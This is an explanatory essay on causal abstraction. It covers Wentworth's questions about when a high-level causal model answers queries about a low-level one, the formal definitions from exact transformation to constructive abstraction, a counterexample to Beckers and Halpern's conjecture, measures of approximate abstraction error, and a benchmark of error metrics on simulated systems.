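# When a high-level causal model gives correct answers about a low-level one

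## Wentworth's question and the causal models needed to state it

Causal abstraction is the study of how a detailed causal model of a system, the low-level model, relates to a coarser one that somebody would like to use in its place, the high-level model. For example, a box of gas contains a huge number of particles, each with its own position and velocity. A physicist who keeps track of only the number of particles, their average energy and the volume of the box can still predict the pressure very precisely, but can't predict where any one particle will be a second from now. Similarly, a street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and the fronts of buildings. People can use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Met, but not to decide where to dig, because that depends on details like the water mains.

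In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth asks which queries a small model can still answer reliably when it discards nearly everything about a system. The gas and the street map are both his examples. A query is any question put to a model, such as what the pressure is, or what it would be if the box were half the size.

Wentworth wants an answer that tolerates some error. An engineer who treats a few transistors as a logic gate counts both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero. Noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output, but the gate is still a good abstraction. Wentworth considers exact abstractions, like the step from 1+1=2 and 2+2=4 to n+n=2n, unusual.

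### Why an agent inside the world needs a small map

Wentworth came to the question from embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts these agents with the "dualistic" agents in the usual theories of rational choice, which stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Its standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a dualistic agent has to be larger than its environment. An embedded agent can't be, because it is part of its environment, so its models have to fit inside the environment they describe.

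In the post, Wentworth calls the model a map and the thing it represents a territory. A paper map of New York cannot record the position of every atom in the streets. Bayesian inference would need even more space, since it requires a representation of every territory that might be the real one. A territory with enough symmetry could allow a perfect compressed copy, but he doubts that this covers many real systems. So the agent has to discard information and still predict something useful, which is what he means by abstraction.

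Wentworth then makes a much larger claim, that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. If abstraction is solved, he writes, the other solutions "will probably just drop out naturally". He offers this as an intuition and says he is not trying to prove it. He also names exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own code to run faster with the same inputs and outputs, which isn't particularly a problem of abstraction. The claim may well be too strong, but the questions he draws from it are worth answering even if embedded agency also requires much else.

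### The list of questions

The post sets out the "simplest" problems that a theory of abstraction would have to solve:

- Which queries does a map support? Someone watches a cartographer at work and has to work out what the finished map will be good for.
- How do queries translate? "How far is Times Square from the Met?" has to become a question about the distance between two symbols on paper, together with the scale.
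- Which classes of queries allow a map much smaller than the territory? The world contains a great many things with bark, branches and leaves. They are similar enough that a compact notion of "tree" lets people predict leaves on a thing when they have seen only its bark and branches.
- Given a territory and a class of queries, how does one build the map that throws out as much as possible and still answers them accurately?
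- Given a map and the queries it answers reliably, which territories could it be a map of?
- How can people use several maps together? A construction crew may need the street map and the water-main map to decide where to dig.

Translation logically comes first, because we need a rule that pairs a query on the map with a query on the territory before we can judge whether the map's answer is right.

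The problem of the smallest map has a neat solution in the smallest case. If the only thing anyone will ever ask is whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Met, then everything worth keeping fits into one number, the probability that the answer is yes given all the data. This doesn't scale. One stored number per query is no longer a compact model when there are millions of queries, and usually nobody can list the queries beforehand. (Wentworth's later research, the subject of the podcast episode AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), approaches this through the information about a system that still counts at a distance from it.)

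For existing theory, Wentworth points to statistical mechanics and the foundations that the physicist E. T. Jaynes gave it. He knew of no other field that explicitly quantified abstraction without hard edges. His post cites no paper on causal abstraction, although Rubenstein and colleagues had published a formal definition in 2017. He later reviewed Beckers and Halpern's definitions in a post in his sequence *Abstraction 2020*.

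### Why the models have to be causal

An agent that is making up its mind compares what would happen if it did one thing with what would happen if it did another, and most of those things it will never do. Wentworth's example is dropping an apple on a table. The agent should be able to work out the result even if it can inspect its own program and see that it is not going to drop the apple. If it maximizes expected utility, it computes the expectation from its map, so the map has to support "what if" queries. Hence three constraints:

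1. The map and the territory are both causal models, possibly with symmetry (repeated structure, such as the same law at every moment in time).
2. "What if" queries on the map correspond naturally to "what if" queries on the territory.
3. The agent has some idea which of those queries on the map concern its own computations and actions. It has to be able to recognize itself.

Wentworth regards these as the minimum an agent needs to plan on the map, act in the territory and have the plan work. The self-recognition requirement applies only to agents, but an economist or an engineer with two causal models of one system equally needs the models' "what if" queries to correspond.

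The usual formal tool is the structural causal model: a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its causes and from outside factors. Take a lamp. Let X be the switch (1 for on) and Y the lamp (1 for lit). There are two outside factors, U for whether somebody has pressed the switch and V for whether the mains are live. The equations are

X = U

Y = X · V

A context is one setting of all the outside factors, so this model has four contexts. In the context U = 0, V = 1, the switch is off and the lamp is dark. An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves the other equations as they are. Setting X to 1 replaces the first equation with X = 1. The lamp then lights in the context U = 0, V = 1, but stays dark in the context U = 0, V = 0 because there is no mains power. Setting Y to 1, for example by wiring the bulb to a battery, lights the lamp and leaves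 the switch in the position determined by U.

Suppose U is 1 with probability one half and V is 1 with probability nine tenths, independently of each other. Someone who walks in and sees the lamp lit can be certain that the switch is on. Someone who lights the lamp from a battery learns nothing about the switch, which is still on with probability one half. Y has the same value in both cases, but the queries are different, and a table of correlations contains the answer to only the first.

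The lamp also shows what goes wrong with the apple. Suppose U is always 0, because the agent in charge of the switch never presses it. The conditional probability that the lamp is lit given that the switch is on is then zero divided by zero, and no amount of watching will supply a number. The intervention query still has an answer, 0.9. (Wentworth calls all such queries counterfactual. Many writers on causality keep that word for queries that hold the actual context fixed, such as whether the lamp would have lit last night, and speak of interventional queries when they average over contexts.)

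Translation becomes a concrete problem once there are causal models on both sides. Wentworth's *Cartographic Processes* (2019), published the day after the post, described two ways for the arrows on a map to correspond to those in a territory. The first, coarse-graining, takes a group of variables whose causes mostly don't overlap with their effects and merges them into a single variable, as when the energies of all the air molecules in a room become a temperature. The second involves a controller, such as a thermostat. A good high-level model of a thermostat has one arrow, from the dial setting to the room temperature, even though the physical system has a sensor, a circuit and a heater, with influence running back and forth between them and the air. The one-arrow model still correctly predicts that turning the dial changes the room's temperature and that forcing the room to some other temperature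 doesn't move the dial.

Wentworth conjectured, informally and without proof, that every such correspondence, where the causal structure of the map follows from that of the territory, combines coarse-graining with processes like the thermostat's. The thermostat example is enough to show that a high-level model can't be judged by whether its diagram looks like a simplified drawing of the low-level one.

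### Maps that change what they describe

A street map doesn't change the streets it describes, but a live traffic map can change the traffic, because drivers read it. Suppose a hundred drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes ten minutes plus one minute for every ten drivers on it. If the map shows the first road as faster and everyone takes it, that road takes twenty minutes and the empty one takes ten, so the forecast has made itself false. The same happens if the map shows the second road as faster. But if the map recommends each road to a random half of the drivers, both take about fifteen minutes, and a forecast of fifteen minutes comes true.

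This is Wentworth's traffic example with numbers added. He concludes that randomization has a natural role when a territory contains its own map, and that the mapmakers end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no change in their own strategy would improve their result. His other case is a troll in the department of transportation who checks the forecast and then closes roads to make it as wrong as possible. Randomizing the forecast seems merely to limit the error, and only if the troll has to act before the random draw. A troll who waits for the published forecast can always falsify it. Suppose the forecast M must be either 1 (the road will be open) or 0 (it will be closed), and the troll makes the outcome Y = 1 − M. The forecast is then wrong whichever value it takes.

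Wentworth planned to leave such cases until later. He expected a solid theory of ordinary maps to settle what the goal of a self-referential map should be. Abram Demski, co-author of the embedded agency paper, objected in the comments that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. He thought it reasonable to treat statements as basically true or false in ordinary cases, but that some non-classical notion of truth might fit better when the outcome depends on the belief. He also thought that probability as a measure of ignorance and probability as the randomness forced on a predictor when the world reacts to the prediction "might be fundamentally different from one another". Demski added that a good part of a map's usefulness comes from its effects on the territory, so whoever chooses the map has to watch for catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies.

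Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability, under an interpretation not yet found that covers both uses. In support, he offered a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, looks at them, and then has to forget their sum while remembering as much else as possible. Another commenter's solution was to write down a random pair of dice values for each possible sum from 2 to 12, but to use the true pair for the sum actually rolled. Someone who rolled a 3 and a 5 ends up with eleven pairs, with the true one listed under 8. Wentworth corrected this by weighting the pairs by how likely each sum was before the roll. The puzzle gives a reason to randomize one's own beliefs that involves only discarding information, not self-reference. This is some evidence for starting with abstraction, though it leaves open whether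 Demski's two kinds of probability are the same.

Later work has taken up self-referential maps only in part, and mostly in Wentworth's own posts. *Cartographic Processes* allows the territory to be the whole process that produces the map, with the map included. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* (2019) considers maps that sit inside a causal diagram, and raises the odd possibility of a variable that can sometimes detect that somebody is running a "what if" query on the model it belongs to. (A variable that compares several readings of one quantity could do this, since a reading set by hand will usually disagree with the others.)

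The academic literature doesn't seem to address self-reference. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviews research that defines maps between structural causal models at different levels. Geiger and colleagues (2025) extend the theory from interventions that replace a variable's equation to ones that transform it in arbitrary ways. In this work, the map is not part of either model. If a forecast reaches the people it is about, the forecaster will have to add it to the low-level model by hand, as another variable with its own effects.

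### Learning over time, and the price of a good map

Demski also objected to picturing an agent as a finite circuit that takes in information, computes for a while and outputs one decision. A reasoner with limited computing power hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows, so we can't expect any single decision to be correct. We can only expect the reasoner to move in the right direction over time. On this view, we should study learning, and a theory of isolated decisions leaves out how the agent came to be in its situation.

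Wentworth agreed that a full theory has to cover learning, but disagreed about what to work on first. He argued that people could see that cats pursue goals, and could find out a fair amount about what cats want, long before anybody knew how cats evolved. He did not expect significant progress on agents that improve over time until somebody understood one-shot agents. Demski thought that the cat example overstated the case, and that the easier discoveries probably lay elsewhere because the static picture had already had most of the attention. Still, Demski had "no sense that you're making a mistake" in studying abstraction in the static setting. Given that concession, their dispute about what a theory of agents should look like matters much less to somebody comparing two fixed models.

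In a shorter comment, VojtaKovarik, whose background is in mathematics and game theory, recalled research on abstractions of games with hidden information, such as poker. The aim is to find the smallest simplified game that achieves a given accuracy. The results are typically discouraging, because finding a near-optimal abstraction is at least as hard as finding a near-optimal solution to the full game. VojtaKovarik was working from memory but expected the same pattern for abstractions in general. If so, every goal on Wentworth's list should include the condition that the map is not too hard to construct. Wentworth called the pointer relevant and said he would look into it.

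The proviso matters most to someone searching for the smallest adequate map. It matters less to someone who already has both models and only wants to check one against the other. Even a search that takes a lot of work can be worthwhile if people then use the map for thousands of queries.

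## Checking for an exact match

Someone who has both models can test for an exact match in four steps:

1. Choose the state map τ, which computes a high-level state from a low-level one. A state is a value for every variable other than the outside factors.
2. Choose the allowed interventions, the ones that the high-level model has to get right. Doing nothing counts as an intervention too.
3. Work out the intervention map ω, which turns each of these into a high-level intervention.
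4. For every context and every allowed intervention, reach a high-level state by two routes and compare. One route carries out the intervention in the low-level model and then applies τ. The other translates the intervention with ω and carries it out in the high-level model.

The models are consistent if the two routes always end in the same state:

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here u is a low-level context, i is an allowed intervention, and L(u, i) is the resulting state of the low-level model. The high-level model has outside factors of its own, so a second map, τ_U, turns the low-level context into a high-level one. H then gives the high-level state. This version of the equation comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which builds on the 2017 definition by Rubenstein and colleagues. A single mismatch rules out an exact match. When variables are continuous,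 nobody can try every case, so the check has to be done algebraically.

### An example with averages

Beckers and Halpern take one of their examples from Rubenstein and colleagues. In a small version, there are two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects:

Y1 = X1 + 2·X2 + V1

Y2 = 2·X1 + X2 + V2

V1 and V2 are outside factors, and two more outside factors determine X1 and X2. The state map τ keeps only the mean of the Xs and the mean of the Ys. Adding the two equations and halving gives

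mean of Y = 3 × mean of X + mean of V

which is the high-level model. With both Vs at zero, X = (0, 2) gives Y = (4, 2) and X = (2, 0) gives Y = (2, 4). The mean of Y is 3 both times.

This works because X1 and X2 have the same total effect. The coefficients of X1 (1 and 2) and of X2 (2 and 1) both sum to 3. In general, with n causes, m effects and coefficients that sum to a for each cause, the high-level coefficient is a·n/m. If the second equation were Y2 = X1 + X2 instead, X = (0, 2) would still give a mean Y of 3, but X = (2, 0) would give 2. The mean of X is 1 in both cases, so no equation could recover the mean of Y from it.

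The allowed interventions are doing nothing, setting both Xs, setting both Ys, and setting all four. Setting X to (0, 2) translates to setting the mean of X to 1. Setting X1 alone is not allowed, because the resulting mean would depend on X2. The same paper has a model of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model includes only each group's total. No high-level intervention corresponds to making voter 3 vote yes, but a campaign that can only choose which of two advertisements to run doesn't need one.

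A state map can also fail by merging values that behave differently. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) describes a case with a single individual for whom X = 1 and Y = 1, but setting X to 2 would make Y = 0. Suppose the high-level model merges the values 1 and 2 of X into one value, also called 1. Then X is already 1 at the high level, yet setting it to 1 changes Y, which is impossible in a structural causal model. If we also allow the low-level intervention that sets X to 1, which leaves Y at 1, then no high-level model of any kind can match the low-level one, because the same high-level intervention would have to produce two different results. Similarly, aspirin doses of 300 to 600 mg can be merged into "took aspirin" only if every one of those doses would have had the same outcome for each person.

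### From the loosest definition to the strictest

Rubenstein and colleagues' *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) introduced the exact transformation. This definition puts a probability distribution on each model's contexts and compares distributions of states rather than single states. The user chooses τ and ω separately. Every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation under ω of some low-level one, and if one low-level intervention extends another, its translation must extend or equal the other's. This definition is the easiest to check because it needs only distributions that experiments can estimate.

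Exact transformation is also very permissive. Beckers and Halpern show that two completely unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. For example, one model could describe a lamp and the other a river, with the empty intervention, which changes nothing, the only one allowed in either. Each model has one context with probability 1. The lamp is lit in the first model's context, and the river is high in the second's. If τ sends every state of the lamp to "river high", the two routes agree. They also agree in the other direction if every state of the river is sent to "lamp lit".

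A coincidence in the probabilities can also hide a real difference between interventions. Suppose a selector S determines which of two fair coins a display shows, and the high-level model contains only the display. The display is equally likely to show heads or tails whichever way S is set, so an exact transformation can translate both interventions as doing nothing. If the coins had different biases, setting S would change the display's probabilities.

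The uniform transformation deals with the coins. It requires that for every distribution on the low-level contexts there is a high-level distribution that gives a match. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to the consistency equation holding context by context. The price is that the user now has to know what the low-level model would do in each context, which experiments on a population generally don't reveal. (They also write that it excludes pairs like the lamp and the river. By the letter of the definition it doesn't: τ has only one output, so the river model can stay in its one context whatever the lamp's distribution is.)

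The next counterexample uses two models with the same binary variables. In the first, X2 copies X1. In the second, X1 and X2 have separate outside causes. The only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs these interventions up, every result is (0, 0) or (1, 1) in both models, and each model is a uniform transformation of the other. But only the first has an arrow from X1 to X2, so someone who relied on the second would wrongly think that setting X1 doesn't affect X2. In another counterexample, the high-level model is supposed to be coarser but is actually more detailed, because it has an extra variable that changes how everything else behaves and has no low-level counterpart.

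The τ-abstraction closes both gaps. The state map τ must reach every high-level state, which also rules out the lamp and the river, and the user no longer chooses ω. Instead, an intervention is translated by applying τ to every low-level state in which the chosen variables have the chosen values. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation sets those variables to those values. Otherwise there is no translation. For example, making voter 3 vote yes leaves the group's total anywhere from 1 to 33. That is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33, so the intervention has no translation. The user loses the freedom to pair interventions as they like, but doesn't need a probability distribution.

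A τ-abstraction still lets the user decide which interventions to allow, and Beckers and Halpern give an example of why this matters. The low-level model contains an object's velocity, height and mass. The high-level model contains its kinetic energy, ½·mass·velocity², and its potential energy, 9.81·mass·height. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if the only low-level interventions the user allows are doing nothing and setting all three variables together.

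The high-level model is not a strong abstraction, which has to cover every high-level intervention and every low-level one that τ can translate. Setting only the mass to 2 still lets velocity and height vary, so every pair of energies remains possible, and the rule translates the intervention as doing nothing. But when velocity, height and mass all start at 1, this intervention doubles the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62.

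A model can also fail to match exactly because some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart. For example, the high-level variables might be the number of black pixels in the upper half of a 100-by-100 grid and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if the whole upper half is black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. No low-level intervention can set the first count to 5,000 and the second to less than 2,500.

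With a strong abstraction, the user can ask the high-level model any "what if" question without consulting a list of permitted ones. But the requirement is stricter than it looks. Beckers and Halpern count the averaging example as strong, but under a literal reading of their rule, it fails in the same way as the energy example. X2 can be any real number, so setting only X1 to 4 still leaves every mean possible, and the rule translates this intervention as doing nothing. Yet in the context where X = (0, 2), the intervention moves the mean from 1 to 3. Leaving out an intermediate step causes the same problem. If a switch controls a relay and the relay controls a lamp, a high-level model with only the switch and the lamp is not a strong abstraction, because setting the relay by hand translates as doing nothing but lights the lamp.

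Constructive abstraction also requires τ to compute each high-level variable from its own separate group of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. The two energies can't meet this condition because both are computed from the mass. But the condition lets the user build and inspect τ one variable at a time. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) shows that such maps also make some computations on approximate matches tractable. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice.

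The version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) seems better for practical use. It starts from the groups and translates only interventions that set whole groups and leave the unmapped variables alone. The averages and the relay both pass under this version.

Zennaro compares definitions by what they fix about the variables and the values. Rubenstein and colleagues, like Beckers and Halpern in their general definition, map whole states to whole states, so one low-level variable can contribute to several high-level ones, as mass does. Rischel's 2020 definition assigns each relevant low-level variable to one high-level variable and ignores the other low-level variables. Otsuka and Saigo (2022) also require the arrows to carry over, which rules out ignoring a variable or reversing a causal link. Under a definition like Rischel's, parts of the constructive condition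 hold automatically. According to *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025), the remaining steps are to check consistency and find a map between the outside factors.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation. They propose a stricter definition, in which each high-level mechanism has to match a piece of the low-level model. If somebody can list the interventions they care about, a τ-abstraction restricted to that list is probably enough. Otherwise, they need one of the stronger kinds of abstraction.

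### Are strong abstractions always constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not specify. If they are right, a user who wants every high-level query to be safe could consider only maps built from separate groups of low-level variables without missing any suitable ones.

Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, thought it was probably wrong to require a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. His example was a fluid model of many colliding particles, which has a density and a momentum for each place. The low-level model can list either each particle's position and momentum or the mass and momentum at each place, with the same information in both descriptions. Separate groups work for the second description but not for the first, because which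 particles belong to a place depends on where they are. He suggested letting the grouping depend on the values of the variables.

A researcher working with Frederick Eberhardt then asked in the comments for a full counterexample. The researcher had also thought the conjecture obviously false, but every attempt to refute it had produced either an abstraction that wasn't strong or a model with causal loops. Wentworth replied that the particle example fails because it is not a τ-abstraction, and that τ-abstraction therefore applies more narrowly than he had thought. He didn't explain why it isn't one. As with the pixels, one obstacle to a strong abstraction is that the densities constrain one another. A particle in one place can't be in another, so no intervention on particles sets the density of one place and leaves the others open.

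In his second counterexample, a random permutation σ scrambles some variables X before they produce the variables Y, and the high-level model has the Ys unscrambled. He was "pretty sure" that this was a strong abstraction and doubted that any constructive τ existed, but he proved neither claim.

The smallest case is easy to check by hand. (The working that follows is new, and comes neither from his comment nor from a paper.) Let X1, X2 and σ be binary, each with its own outside factor. If σ = 0, then Y1 = X1 and Y2 = X2. If σ = 1, then Y1 = X2 and Y2 = X1. The high-level model has its own X1 and X2, together with Z1 = X1 and Z2 = X2, and no σ. The state map copies the Xs and undoes the swap, so (Z1, Z2) is (Y1, Y2) when σ = 0 and (Y2, Y1) when σ = 1. The rule for τ-abstractions then gives these translations:

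| Low-level intervention | Translation |
|---|---|
| Set σ only | Do nothing |
| Set Y1 only, or Y2 only | None |
| Set σ = 0 and Y1 = a | Set Z1 = a |
| Set σ = 0 and Y2 = a | Set Z2 = a |
| Set σ = 1 and Y1 = a | Set Z2 = a |
| Set σ = 1 and Y2 = a | Set Z1 = a |
| Set Y1 and Y2 to the same value a, leave σ | Set Z1 = Z2 = a |
| Set Y1 and Y2 to different values, leave σ | None |
| Set σ, Y1 and Y2 | Set Z1 and Z2 |

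Interventions on X1 and X2 translate to themselves and combine freely with these. Of the 243 possible low-level interventions, 189 have a translation, and the translations cover every high-level intervention. Consistency holds for all 189. For example, setting σ = 1 and Y1 = a leaves Y2 equal to X1, so (Z1, Z2) = (X1, a), which is also the result of setting Z2 = a in the high-level model. Setting σ alone changes the Ys but never the Zs. So this is a strong abstraction. Neither model has a causal loop.

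No constructive τ exists. In the high-level model, Z1 depends on X1, so the group for Z1 must contain a low-level variable that depends on others, and only Y1 and Y2 do. The same holds for Z2, so one group contains Y1 and the other contains Y2. That leaves X1, X2 and σ for the groups for the high-level X1 and X2, so at least one of those groups has a single variable. But no single variable controls Y1 in every context. X1 has no effect on it when σ = 1, X2 has none when σ = 0, and σ has none when X1 = X2. The same is true of Y2 with the values of σ exchanged. In such a context, setting the single variable does not change the group that should follow it, whereas in the high-level model each Z always follows its X.

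The conjecture is therefore false unless the technical conditions exclude variables like σ. Calling such a condition minor would be odd, because switches and routers are so common.

Wentworth's version needs a correction because he gave each Y its own random noise. Setting σ then changes which noise term ends up in Z1, but the translation still does nothing. If the noise terms all have the same distribution, the difference averages out, as with the two fair coins. But it remains in individual contexts, which a τ-abstraction doesn't permit. The example works if there is no noise, or if the noise moves with the Xs.

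There seems to be no published proof of the conjecture. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) say they have counterexamples, but these don't appear to be strong abstractions in Beckers and Halpern's sense. In one, the meaningful quantities lie along diagonal directions, like the sum and difference of two variables A and B. Setting only A or only B fixes neither quantity, and setting both variables fixes both quantities, so no low-level intervention sets the sum alone. In the other, three quantities lie in a plane, so they can't vary independently. Lorenz and Tull say that Englberger and Dhami's definition of abstraction needs a fix, and that the fixed definition is a special case of constructive abstraction.

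Geiger and colleagues, like Ibeling and Icard, define constructive abstraction directly from a grouping, so their definitions work whether or not the conjecture is true. Geiger and colleagues also let the user rewrite the low-level model in new variables, without losing information, before grouping them. In the swap example, the user can replace Y1 and Y2 with their unscrambled versions. Each high-level variable then has its own group, and σ is an unmapped variable with no effect on the other variables.

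## Measuring the error of an approximate match

Few scientific models would pass the exact check. Chalupka and colleagues (2016) built a high-level model of El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. Their low-level variables were wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations, with wind as a cause of temperature. They looked for a coarse wind variable and a coarse temperature variable such that setting the first would have a definite effect on the second, whichever wind pattern produced the setting. One state of their temperature variable corresponds to what people commonly call an El Niño, but the high-level model matched the low-level one only approximately. That is to be expected, because a summary of so many measurements will usually merge some wind patterns whose effects differ slightly. The ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases, but physicists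 find it very useful. So for most models the practical question is how large the errors are.

### The error as a distance between two answers

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern turn the exact check into a measurement in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. Both routes in the consistency equation end in a high-level state. Instead of asking whether the two states are equal, they take the distance between them:

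d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The abstraction error is the largest such distance over all contexts u and allowed interventions i. The map between contexts, τ_U, plays only a minor role, so the definition uses whichever τ_U makes the error smallest. An error of zero means the high-level model is a τ-abstraction. An error of at most α means none of the high-level model's predictions about the allowed interventions is off by more than α.

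The averaging example shows how this works. Change the second equation to Y2 = 2·X1 + 2·X2, and leave Y1 = X1 + 2·X2 as it was, with both Vs at zero. The mean of Y is now 1.5·X1 + 2·X2. Since X2 has a larger total effect than X1, the mean of X no longer determines the mean of Y. Suppose that someone nevertheless uses the high-level model

mean of Y = 3.5 × mean of X

Fix one context, in which X = (1, 1), and allow five settings of X:

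| X set to | Mean of X | Mean of Y, low-level | Mean of Y, high-level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The worst-case error is 0.5. No other equation could lower it, because a mean of 1 can lead to 3, 3.5 or 4, and this one already gives the midpoint, 3.5. This error comes from the choice of variables, so adjusting the coefficient won't reduce it.

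### What the number depends on

The user first has to choose the distance. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern deliberately leave this choice open, because people who study the same data care about different things. One researcher may ignore errors about height, while another cares mostly about them. A high-level model can therefore have a low error and still be wrong about a variable that the distance ignores.

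Older measures avoid this choice by counting differences between two causal diagrams. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ. Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance (2015) counts the pairs for which the diagrams give different distributions for one variable when the other is set. But these counts don't reflect the size of each error, and both measures require the two models to have the same variables, while a low-level model and a high-level one have different variables.

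If the contexts have probabilities, we can average the distance over them instead of using the worst context, and then take the largest average across interventions. This makes no difference in the example, because setting both Xs overrides the context, so setting X to (0, 2) always gives an error of 0.5. Averaging would matter for predictions about the system without interventions. If X were naturally (1, 1) in 90% of contexts and (0, 2) in the rest, those predictions would be off by 0.05 on average.

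To average over the interventions too, we need to know how people carry them out. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't usually freeze half of it and superheat the other half, although the average temperature could be the same. A heater with a fan spreads the warm air fairly evenly. We represent this knowledge with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a given high-level intervention. The error is then the largest expected distance for any high-level intervention.

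Suppose that a mean of 1 comes from (1, 1) 90% of the time and from (0, 2) and (2, 0) 5% of the time each. The expected error is

0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05

Means of 0 and 2 each have only one allowed low-level version, with no error, so the error of the whole model is 0.05. This is a tenth of the worst-case error for the same two models. If the three versions become equally likely, the error rises to about 0.33. An average error is only meaningful together with its intervention distribution, and that distribution needs supporting evidence.

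A user who can tolerate small errors but not large ones may prefer a third measure, the probability that the error reaches some threshold β. With β = 0.5, it is 10% in the 90% case. It also matters whether errors in opposite directions can cancel. Over many trials, the low-level mean of Y averages exactly 3.5, so somebody who needs only the long-run average has a perfect model. The formal definition doesn't allow cancelling and gives 0.05. (The paper's caption for the El Niño case instead describes the distance between the two averages, which would be zero here.)

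### How errors combine

People often reach a high-level model in several steps. To get from real particles to the ideal gas law, a physicist can first pretend that the particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction.

The error bound depends on whether the approximation comes before or after the abstraction. If an exact abstraction comes first and the high-level approximation is within α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the state map can magnify its error, and the bound becomes k·α, where k is the largest ratio of a high-level distance to the low-level distance that caused it. For example, suppose a high-level variable is the total of 100 low-level variables, and the low-level distance is the largest error in any one of them. If each variable is 0.01 too high,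 the total is 1 too high, so k is 100. If the high-level variable were the mean instead, k would be 1.

Some approximate abstractions can't be split into two such steps. For example, suppose a switch controls a relay that controls a lamp, and one high-level variable combines the switch and the lamp while the other represents the relay. Setting either variable can then change the other, so no high-level model without a causal loop can match exactly, whatever its equations.

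Changing the low-level model is easier. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* shows (Theorem 5.6) that if the map is constructive, meaning that it computes each high-level variable from its own group of low-level variables, one can always find new low-level equations that make the high-level model an exact abstraction. Finding them takes time polynomial in the number of allowed interventions times the number of contexts. However, the theorem doesn't bound how far the new low-level model lies from the old one. In the averaging example, Y1 = 1000 and Y2 = 3.5·X1 + 3.5·X2 − 1000 would give an exact match, provided the variables can take such values. With finitely many states, every high-level model whose variables and interventions fit the map has a finite error, so the theorem applies even to very inaccurate ones.

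A similar problem arises when abstractions are chained, as when a processor is described first by its transistors, then by its logic gates, then by the instructions it carries out. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), Rischel and Weichwald argue that the errors of the individual steps should bound the error of the whole chain, and they construct a framework for finite causal models in which this holds.

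*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an average error. If the step from transistors to gates has an error of 0.02 and the step from gates to instructions has an error of 0.03, the error from transistors to instructions is at most 0.05. This requires a suitable distance, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular alternative, the bound has an extra term. The intervention distributions also have to fit together. If someone tested the second step on gate settings that the first step rarely involves, the sum of the two errors is not guaranteed to bound the total error.

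### A benchmark with known answers

To test whether an error formula that is sensible on paper also detects bad models in practice, Méloux and colleagues collected ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. The systems are a gas of 128 particles, two heat-flow systems, a model of a magnet, a population of predators and prey, a gene network from the fly embryo, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small neural network compiled from a known program.

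The benchmark also includes deliberately broken versions of each pair of models. One version of the processor has a bit stuck at zero. In a broken model of the logic circuit, "or" replaces "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true). One version of the gas is too dense for the ideal gas law. A good metric should give the correct pairs a low error and the broken ones a high error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paper's cut-offs are at most 0.10 for a correct pair and at least 0.15 for a broken one. These cut-offs are based on the benchmark results, so they may not carry over to other systems.

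Many of the more than thirty metrics failed early. Some didn't apply widely enough. Measures of whole trajectories need a system that changes over time, and one metric requires a finite list of possible values. Others gave high errors to correct explanations. These included scores based on the information bottleneck, which rewards compressing the input while keeping what predicts the output, and Sobol indices, which measure how much each input contributes to the variation in the output. The test of Sobol indices was somewhat unfair, because several systems had fewer samples than the method needs. Other metrics missed many of the broken pairs. Metrics that compare the effects of interventions through an abstraction map did best overall.

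Six smaller experiments then tested for faults that don't show up in ordinary operation. In one, the low-level model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The broken high-level model computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔·m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so comparing outputs can't reveal the mistake, but setting m by hand does.

The benchmark's proposed metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), is the average distance between the two routes over randomly sampled interventions. Some of the samples overwrite the unmapped variables, which the high-level model leaves out as irrelevant, with random values. This should make no difference if the variables really are irrelevant. The table compares CAE with a version that lacks this test and with interchange intervention accuracy, a metric for neural networks that copies an internal value from one run into another and checks only the output.

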